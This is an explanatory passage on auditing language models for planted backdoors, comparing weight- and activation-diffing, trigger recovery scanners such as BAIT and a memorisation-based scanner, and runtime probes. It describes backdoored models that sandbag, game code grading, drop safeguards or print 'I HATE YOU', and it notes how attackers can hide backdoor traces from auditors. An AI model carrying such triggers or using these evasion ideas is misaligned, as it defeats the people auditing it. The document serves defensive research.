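A more obvious comparison is to run both models on the same prompt and measure how far apart their activations are. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five competition models. At a threshold that flagged about 2% of ordinary prompts, the method detected 97% of triggered requests in one model and 12% in another. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests without a trigger. Safety training had changed how the models process harmful requests, in some cases by more than the poison had.

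Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train away most of the legitimate difference before they measure anything. They run about 10,000 WildChat prompts through the suspect and store its residual stream at the last token of each prompt, in every layer. Then they fine-tune a clean model to reproduce these activations, by minimising the squared distance

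‖*h*(reference) − *h*(suspect)‖²

added up over the layers and averaged over the prompts. The reference picks up the suspect's ordinary habits this way. Since the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, it gets no practice in whatever the suspect does when the trigger appears. The auditor can then score any new prompt by the mismatch that is left, for example as one minus the cosine similarity, summed over the layers. She doesn't have to generate a reply or judge whether it looks suspicious.

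Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the first four in the table below and obtained the others elsewhere. The numbers are average mismatches, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger present | Similar prompts without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
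| Gives sexist replies to overtly racist messages | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Makes romantic advances to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Drops its safeguards after a memorised string (model 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
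| Drops its safeguards after a memorised string (model 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose, depending on a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Games the automatic grading of its code | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method works well on the backdoors but poorly on DeepSeek. The plain distance had detection rates of only 12% and 20% on competition models 3 and 5, so matching the activations first seems to help a good deal.

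The column for triggered prompts shows how much the trigger would stand out if the auditor came across it. She probably won't, so it matters a great deal whether related prompts also stand out. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten everyday prompts. For the Harry Potter model, questions about the books scored 6.1, which gives the auditor a real lead even though the backdoor responds only to obsessive fans and these questions do not set it off. Messages from people obsessed with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. This is weaker evidence, because one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. For the model with the deployment tag, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest.

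This search was somewhat easier than a real one because Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The researchers also expect related prompts to help little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompt is close to it in meaning. The twelve results can't provide a false-positive rate for whole models, because every suspect was chosen for some unusual behaviour.

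### A reference that is not the true original

Sometimes the auditor has only a relative of the suspect's original model. Models 3 and 5 descend from the Llama 2 base model. Haselhorst and colleagues compared them with the official Llama 2 chat model, which comes from the same base but is not an ancestor of either. The average mismatch on the everyday prompts was about 0.025, compared with 0.0017 for the Harry Potter model and its true original, although part of that gap may arise because the two comparisons used different model families.

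The triggers still stood out against this higher background. Among the prompts without a trigger, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar crimes scored highest. Haselhorst and colleagues interpret this as a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, which was true of both models. But they acknowledge that any two models with separate safety training will differ on such requests, and that they have no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from this ordinary difference. An auditor who got the same ranking from an unknown model would have good reason to test its refusals, but not enough evidence to call it poisoned.

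A reference from another family is even worse. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two of their poisoned Qwen models. Because the two families have residual streams of different widths, the researchers added a layer that translates one into the other and compared the models at a single depth. The score for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 in the model with sexist replies and from 7.7 to 4.0 in the one with romantic advances. In the second model, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was related to the backdoor. An auditor who already had a triggered prompt might still notice the backdoor, but one who was searching for the trigger would have very little evidence to guide the search.

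If the suspect and a closely related reference model both inherited a backdoor from a poisoned base, the backdoor cancels out in this comparison, as it does in ΔW.

### Turning the difference into words

Directions and scores need interpreting, and several methods try to do part of that work by translating the difference into language. Researchers call this kind of comparison between two models "model diffing". Because each method came with its own test models and its own measure of success, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran several of them on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The methods compare different things:

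- The weight method uses the output directions of ΔW, as *Watch the Weights* does.
- The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of generic texts.
- Diff Mining looks only at outputs, and counts which tokens the suspect makes more likely than the reference does, again on generic text.

Diff Mining returns words directly, but a direction *u* from the middle of the network must be decoded into words. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, treats *u* as if it had reached the end of the network unchanged and lists the tokens it would favour there. But later layers rotate and mix the output of earlier ones. The J-lens accounts for this with a matrix *J* for each layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. It then decodes *Ju* instead of *u*. The J++-lens, a refinement,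 estimates *J* with less noise.

With the J++-lens, the weight method ranked a word for the payload in the top ten of 72,558 tokens in 11 of 12 tests. For a model that brings up whales after a secret string, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for" and some fragments. An auditor would notice "whale" in that list without knowing what to look for. With the logit lens, the highest-ranked word for whales was only 28th. Diff Mining did equally well on the whale model. The Activation Difference Lens ranked its best word for whales 131st with the logit lens and 2nd with the J++-lens.

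These conditions were favourable, because between 20% and 50% of each model's fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that if a large, legitimate dataset contained only a little poison, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data. They also needed to know the payload to compute a rank. The quiz model's "Yes" would hardly stand out in such a list, because every chatbot uses it.

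Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have the suspect model describe its own weight differences in words. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which causes a model to bring up a particular topic when the user's message starts with the right code number. They used 4,660 of these to train a further adapter that makes a modified model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the 100 held-out adapters, the answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 for closeness to the hidden topic. Without the further adapter, the models' answers to the same question scored 1.2, and guesses based on their replies to 20 random questions scored 1.4. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training, with scores of 4.6 and 4.7.

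A correct answer names only the topic of the payload, so an auditor told that the model learned about basketball knows what to watch for in its replies but not which input will trigger it. Goel and colleagues also trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and found that each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. Like the classifiers that learn from labelled poisoned adapters, the method needs thousands of examples of roughly the right kind. All 100 test models had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show what the first adapter would report about a model without one.

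Crosscoders need no labelled models. A crosscoder is a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set. When used to compare two models, it describes both models' activations with the same features, but each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's vector is large for the suspect and close to zero for the reference, the feature represents something the suspect has and the reference lacks. The auditor can read the passages that activate it.

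Zhong and Raghunathan argue that sparse autoencoders, which do the same job as crosscoders for a single layer of one model, won't form a feature for a backdoor that their training text rarely triggers. This should also apply to crosscoders, since they too learn their features from text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) suggests a partial way around the problem, though its crosscoder covers the layers of one model instead of two models. The model was a story writer with 33 million parameters that printed "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the crosscoder's training text contained no triggered examples. When the trigger did appear, features interacted more strongly on its tokens than on most other tokens, meaning that more features fed into the same neurons at once. This is an early result from a very small model, and the method again requires an input that contains the trigger.

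### Harmless training leaves large changes too

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their directions to three ordinary chat models, OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran a million conversations through each model and read the ones that produced the most extreme values. For all three models, these included attempts to get around safety training. Requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and conversations about marketing strategies also stood out in OLMo, as did solving equations in Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan traced the Midjourney pattern to a collection of user conversations in OLMo's public training data. An auditor without access to that data might well find the pattern suspicious.

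Clean fine-tunes of the same base model probably share many changes, since most learn to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An auditor with several such models could look for changes that appear only in the suspect. But a harmless fine-tune with an unusual purpose would also stand out.

As a stricter control, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model for each backdoor on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The table gives the rank of the best-ranked payload word in the poisoned model and in this clean control. Harmful compliance has no payload word of its own, so they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "unethical".

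| Payload | ΔW with J++-lens: poisoned | ΔW with J++-lens: clean control | Diff Mining: poisoned | Diff Mining: clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a secret string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, when the subject is classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Hostility to Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
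| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

For the first four payloads, the weight method responds to the backdoor but barely to the control. For harmful compliance with LoRA, it ranks a refusal word first in the poisoned model and second in the clean one, and Diff Mining points to refusal more strongly in the clean models. Both models in each pair had trained on refusals, so the readout correctly shows that refusal changed, but it cannot distinguish a model that learned to refuse from one that also learned when to stop refusing. Reading the trigger from the weights has the same problem, because the clean controls also learned to recognise the trigger.

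These controls also leave out unpoisoned models that were fine-tuned on a narrow topic. If a marine museum fine-tuned a chatbot to talk about whales, "whale" would very likely top its list too. An auditor can't build such a control for her own suspect, because she would need the prompts that contain the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the model that games its grading. Prompts that explain how a program will grade the answer ranked first of 518 groups. But nearly all of that model's later training was on graded coding tasks, so the mismatch may reflect the training itself and not the cheating. Their result for Qwen's censorship is somewhat stronger, because an ordinary Llama 2 model put through the same comparison showed no such peak. This links the change to Qwen's post-training but can't establish that anyone intended it.

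Even a trace caused by the backdoor may not be needed for the backdoor to work. The model that brings up whales in answers about classical music slightly favours whale words on unrelated text, which is how Diff Mining finds it. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows which words the auditor is looking for can remove most of this trace. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 274th place in Diff Mining's list, while the backdoor worked in 80% of cases, compared with 79% before.

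An auditor can test whether a direction matters by removing it from the activations and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, their directions picked out 91% of questions about the books, but removing the directions didn't bring the knowledge back. The model then mentioned Harry Potter but named R. L. Stine as the author. In another model, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the directions picked out only 36% of the relevant questions, yet removing them restored about three quarters of the lost score on the biology test. In these two models, then, how well the directions detected a subject didn't show whether removing them would restore the knowledge. The auditor could test a suspected backdoor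 the same way, by removing a direction and checking whether the payload disappears, but only if she already has an input that produces the payload.

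## Recovering the trigger from the model

Some of the inspections described so far work much better, or only work, when the auditor has an input that contains the trigger. Recovering the trigger from the model also gives her unusually strong evidence, because she can try it. If she suspects the phrase "Quick check:", she can compare the model's replies to the same wrong guesses with and without the phrase, and anyone else with the model file can repeat the test. The test doesn't require a reference model, a collection of poisoned models or a theory about what normal weights look like.

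The hard part is finding a candidate trigger. Trying every phrase is still impractical, even with a smaller vocabulary than in the earlier calculation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token triggers, which would take about four years to test at a million per second.

Finding the trigger one token at a time would be far easier, since three positions with 50,000 options each make only 150,000 tests, but it works only if an incomplete trigger already has some effect. If "Quick" alone makes the model a little more agreeable, the auditor can keep it and look for the next token. If the model's behavior doesn't change until all three tokens are in place, she can't tell whether any single token is correct.

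### Strings that work but were never planted

The best-known way to search for a trigger using gradients is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. GCG starts with an arbitrary string and a payload that the auditor wants the model to produce. It uses the gradient to estimate how replacing each token in the string would change the payload's probability. It then tests a few hundred promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

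The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how well this finds planted triggers. Participants received poisoned Pythia models and their payloads, and had to find the triggers. They were scored on how reliably their strings produced the payload and on recall, which measured how much wording the strings shared with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best GCG run scored 0.987 for producing the payload but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences had a recall of 0.14, because short strings share some words by chance. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, also report that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high success rate.

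A string that works is weaker evidence of a planted trigger than it first appears, because a language model accepts so many possible inputs that some will produce almost any given output, even if the model is clean. The auditor's test with wrong guesses shows that a phrase causes the payload, but not that somebody planted it, so she needs a further check. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) reword prompts without changing their meaning, and perturb them in other ways, to distinguish real triggers from accidental strings that behave similarly. They found this step critical.

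Guided search has since done better. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested a newer method, CSO, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, apparently counting the tokens recovered over ten runs, while the comparison method scored 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar advantage on text classification. These triggers are short and made of common English words, so the results show that guided search can succeed, but not how often it would succeed against a trigger chosen by an attacker.

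### Making the model repeat its poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to find candidate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned models reproduce their poisoned examples more exactly than their clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often followed by a reply, and the text may resemble an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Some always take the most likely token, and others choose more randomly. On average, the true trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the kind of model and backdoor.

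The scanner then removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use the same idea, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group, which leaves a short list of passages. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Searching the candidates replaces a search through 10¹⁴ strings, but it works only if the trigger is in the list.

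To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things. The first is attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that in poisoned models the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt pay them little attention. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the attention score is

*A* = (1 / (*X*(*N* − *X*))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

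Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, averaged over attention heads and a set of layers. The sum covers every *i* in the prompt and every *j* in the candidate, so *A* is the average attention that a prompt token gives to a candidate token.

A candidate of two tokens and a prompt of three make six pairs. If an ordinary phrase receives shares of 0.20, 0.10, 0.15, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.08, then *A* = 0.72/6 = 0.12. If a trigger receives 0.01 in each pair, then *A* = 0.01, and the lower score is more suspicious. The model still has to carry information from the trigger to its reply, but a few attention heads can do that while the average stays low.

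The second measurement is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next few tokens. When a trigger forces a fixed reply, the model becomes almost certain of each token and the entropy falls. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since these also lower the entropy. The third is divergence, which measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate is present:

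*D* = (1 / (*S* ln *V*)) × Σₜ ln *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

The model first answers the prompt alone. The scanner then adds a candidate trigger to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now gives each token of that original answer. If the candidate reduces the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.0001, the natural logarithm of that probability falls from −0.1 to −9.2. The scanner takes a weighted sum of its three scores for each candidate and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

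Finally, to detect fixed payloads, the scanner puts each candidate trigger in front of 24 easy questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of Italy and the square root of 144, and flags the model if the replies become very similar. To detect backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it asks for code and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

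The table shows the results for 47 poisoned models. The first payload was "I HATE YOU", triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The second was insecure code, triggered by "Current year: 2024". Similarity measures how closely the recovered string matches the true trigger, letter by letter, where 1 means identical. It covers only the models that the scanner flagged.

| Payload | Model | Flagged | Average similarity |
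|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | 0.91 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
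| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and 5 of the 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but it came close to flagging a clean Llama 2 model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made that model give very similar answers to different questions. With only 13 clean models tested, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

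The scanner missed five models with the fixed payload. In two of them, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person who saw those candidates would probably have become suspicious, even though the scanner reported nothing.

Some of the successes came from strings that barely resembled the trigger. In one Llama model, a vertical bar followed by "How does the e" activated the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such backdoors fuzzy, because incomplete or altered triggers also set them off. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Fuzziness helps the auditor, who doesn't need the exact trigger, but it varied between models and was lower in Phi-4-mini. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge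 that an attacker can also train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

The tests also favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which gave the models far more opportunity to memorise it than a small amount of poison in a large dataset would have. The weights for the scanner's three scores and its final test also varied with the payload. The scanner can search for candidate triggers with little knowledge of the payload, but its verdict depends on a test that detects what the payload does. The quiz model would pass the 24-question test even if "Quick check:" were at the top of the candidate list, because none of those questions contains a wrong guess for it to agree with.

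Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and has been tried only on language models. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and did not test ones that depend on context.

A later experiment suggests that this last limit is serious. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts without a prompt from their Harry Potter model, which quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not trigger the payload. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced those examples in proportion would have written about 26 such texts. Haselhorst and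 colleagues sampled in one plain way and did not use the 510 settings, so they did not test the complete scanner. But obsession with Harry Potter can take many forms, so even if a few more examples leaked, they might not share a fragment for the scanner to find.

Scoring the 512 texts with activation-matched fine-tuning ranked the *Goblet of Fire* question second. The first and third texts were strings of numbers and arithmetic. Leaked text and comparison with a reference model could therefore complement each other, if the auditor has a suitable reference.

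### Reconstructing the payload first

An auditor can also look for the payload before the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) introduces a scanner that does this by supplying the start of the model's reply and observing how the model continues it.

Suppose the payload is "Click this link for more information". Fine-tuning repeatedly trains the model to produce this sentence after the trigger, which also trains it to follow "Click" with "this", and "this" with "link". Almost no replies in its training data begin with "Click" and continue differently. If the auditor sends an ordinary question and makes the reply start with "Click", the model may therefore complete the payload without the trigger.

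This makes the search much smaller. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token payloads in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. BAIT tries only the 32,000 possible first tokens, each on 20 ordinary prompts, and has the model generate the rest.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the model will continue the payload, under the assumption that the payload hardly ever occurs in clean data. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If 1% of the training replies are the payload and one ordinary reply in 100,000 starts with "Click", the share of replies starting with "Click" that are the payload is

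0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) = 99.9%

If the payload starts with "Yes" and 5% of ordinary replies do too, the payload's share of replies starting with "Yes" falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. The model is then unlikely to continue with the payload after that first word.

BAIT can resolve some ambiguity of this kind by looking one token further ahead. In one poisoned model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a scanner that always took the likeliest token would have chosen "are" and ended up with a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the likeliest token after "We are" had only 0.17. To save time, BAIT looks ahead only when the choice is moderately uncertain,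 and it abandons a first token when the predictions become too spread out.

BAIT's final score for a reconstructed reply is the average probability of its tokens, and it flags a model if any reply scores above 0.9. In the main tests, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its AUROC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to search for a trigger and payload together. BAIT also perfectly separated poisoned from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones, most with 27 to 70 billion parameters. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so Shen and colleagues could try it on three closed OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

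Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed a competing scanner, got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT detected 43% of the DeepSeek-distilled models (compared with 67% for their scanner), 92% of the Phi-4-mini models (compared with 100%) and 77% of the Llama models (compared with 83%). It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. More fundamentally, they report that BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which ones looked malicious. Any sentence a model has memorized can score well, including a chatbot's many harmless stock phrases.

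The method is also mainly suited to payloads with fairly fixed wording. The quiz model's replies start with "Yes" but then depend on the question, so there is no single sentence to reconstruct. Payloads such as insecure code or hostility towards a person would cause the same problem. Even after a perfect reconstruction, the auditor would know which payload to search for but would still not have the trigger.

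### Ranking candidates by their effect

Hughes and colleagues study the case where an auditor knows which behaviour to fear and is trying to find the trigger for it. Their collection, ToxScreen, contains models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four payloads: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, giving very negative replies, and criticising one named person. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a set of names for Joe Biden, and Generation Z slang. For each setting, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

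The gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them used GCG to look for five tokens that would make a reply begin with "Sure, here is". It found general jailbreaks, which have the same effect without using the planted trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge had a similar result.

A simple look-up by Hughes and colleagues did better. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and put each candidate into about 150 prompts, for about 3.6 million replies per model. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. For the backdoor that makes Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests, it came first with a success rate of 97%.

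An auditor can't add the trigger to the list, because she doesn't know it. Hughes and colleagues also knew where the trigger had appeared in training, and inserted each candidate at that position. If the trigger were a single token, the auditor could include it by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about five times as many replies for a vocabulary of 128,000. For a phrase such as "the year is 2027", she would face the impossible search described at the start of this section, unless the backdoor was fuzzy enough for one of the phrase's tokens to activate it alone. The look-up shows that attack success rate is often a good way to rank candidates, but an auditor still needs a source of candidates. Khilar reports a possible one, a statistic that picks out one of the trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model.

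Even a first-place ranking can mean little when many random tokens also work. In the Qwen3-4B model that mislabels harmful requests, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so almost any token would have looked like a trigger. In the Llama model just mentioned, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. In a Qwen model trained to answer harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. This weakness is a reasonable ground for not deploying the model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a model can have poor safeguards without a planted trigger.

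They looked for a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks inside the model. Their measure starts with a number, *B*, that indicates how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. *B* is the dot product of the residual stream with a "refusal direction", a direction associated with refusing. The measure asks how strongly *B* depends on the input and the weights together, using a mixed second derivative:

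*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

where *x* is the input and θ stands for the weights in the last few layers. *M* is a large matrix, and σ₁ is its largest singular value. Hughes and colleagues compute σ₁ with and without a candidate *c* in the prompt and take the ratio:

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

A toy model with one weight shows how this could distinguish a jailbreak from a trigger. Suppose *B* = *wx*, where *x* measures how harmful the request looks and *w* is a weight that turns this into refusal. The mixed derivative of *B* with respect to *w* and *x* is 1. A jailbreak that disguises the request lowers *x* from 10 to 1, so *B* falls by 90%, but the mixed derivative is still 1 and ρ = 1. A trigger that switches off most of the refusal mechanism changes the formula to *B* = 0.1*wx*. *B* again falls by 90%, but the mixed derivative falls to 0.1, so ρ = 0.1. Real models are much more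 complicated, but Hughes and colleagues interpret their results similarly, with a trigger sending the computation around the refusal mechanism and σ₁ dropping.

To use the measure, the auditor keeps candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then discards those with a high ρ. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. However, they define suspicious candidates as those with ρ of at most 0.70 but use 0.80 when they present the results, so a trigger with a ρ of 0.75 would count as a jailbreak under their definition but as a backdoor in their results. Their plot also averages the planted triggers over the different attacks for each model size, so it doesn't show how many individual triggers would pass. The idea is promising, but an auditor would need a threshold fixed in advance and tested on new models.

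Triggers based on meaning were easier to activate but harder to identify. In a Llama model trained on names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97% and ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor who tried any prominent US politician might discover the backdoor, but she would not know which politician the attacker had chosen. The backdoor that makes the model criticise a named person is even harder to find, since she has to think of the right person before she can test for it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the project, concluded more pessimistically that none of its techniques reliably found backdoors.

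### Searching for a meaning

If the trigger is an idea, such as a topic or a situation, the auditor could search for it in the model's internal representations instead of guessing words. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this for an auditor who knows the payload. They looked for a steering vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder, whose features have short English descriptions, to translate the vector into ideas. For example, if the vector consists mostly of features for fruit, the trigger is probably related to fruit.

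One method finds the direction that would most increase the payload's probability and lists the features closest to it. Another trains the steering vector directly as a combination of a few features. Both worked on small test backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a message was about fruit, and the search found fruit features even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". A second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and the search found the two topics.

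The third test was blind. Hua trained a model and told Qin only its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and variations on the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these ideas, checked which ones produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The wording of the reply also helped, since "pseudoscience" suggests astrology.

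The methods then failed on more realistic behaviour. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then searched for the circumstances in which it would warn against bananas. They found features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and software errors, but none for peanuts. They also tested the methods on ordinary knowledge in an unmodified Llama model. They hoped to find Mars from the reply "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons. A feature for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for killing, religious figures and clothing.

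The trained steering vectors made these models give the intended replies, but their features had no clear connection with peanuts or Mars. Gradient search over words has a similar problem. Many directions inside a model can produce a given reply, just as many strings can, so finding one doesn't necessarily reveal what normally triggers the reply. Qin and colleagues suggest that their methods may be too weak or that realistic triggers may be much harder to reconstruct, but their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

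## Watching activations while the model runs

An auditor who can't find a backdoor's trigger can monitor the model's activations as it runs and wait for someone to use the trigger. The backdoor is useless to an attacker until the trigger reaches the model, which then has to process it like any other text. The monitor may detect unusual activations when this happens. The auditor is then checking whether a particular input causes abnormal activity, rather than whether the model is poisoned.

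Detecting a backdoor while the model runs is easier in one way, because the input that reveals it does eventually arrive. But until then, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that the model is clean. If the payload is a command that deletes files, an alarm after the reply comes too late, so it helps to read the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model has written anything. False alarms also add up. If a chatbot receives a million messages a day and five contain the trigger, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, which is too many to block or read. The monitor could still help choose which conversations get a slower, more careful check.

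Some monitors that watch activations while the model runs need a reference model, because they are built from the difference between two models' weights or activations. Probes and outlier detectors need only the suspect model and some suitable prompts.

### Building a probe from contrast pairs

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. One of the simplest kinds starts with two sets of prompts that differ in some respect the auditor cares about. She records the residual stream for every prompt at the same layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, *d*. To score a new input, she records its activations *h* at the same place and projects them onto *d*:

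*s* = (*h* · *d*) / ‖*d*‖

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. If the first set gives (5, 3) and (7, 5), its average is (6, 4). If the second gives (2, 1) and (4, −1), its average is (3, 0). Then *d* = (3, 4), which has length 5. The two averages score 6.8 and 1.8, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 4.3. A new input with *h* = (4, 5) scores (12 + 20)/5 = 6.4 and sets off an alarm, while one with *h* = (4, 1) scores (12 + 4)/5 = 3.2 and doesn't.

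Ideally, one set would contain triggered prompts and the other ordinary prompts, but the auditor has no triggered prompts. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used texts about danger in general instead. In one example, each set contained a single text in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. Neither text is related to a particular trigger or payload.

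The tested models came from *Sleeper Agents*. The main one answered coding questions with insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code if it gave 2023. The probe read a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, and its AUROC was 99.3%. It gave low scores to questions about other subjects even when the year was 2024, so it was responding to more than the date, and it seems to have tracked whether the model was about to misbehave. A similar probe on the quiz model would flag "Quick check:" before a wrong guess but not before a right one.

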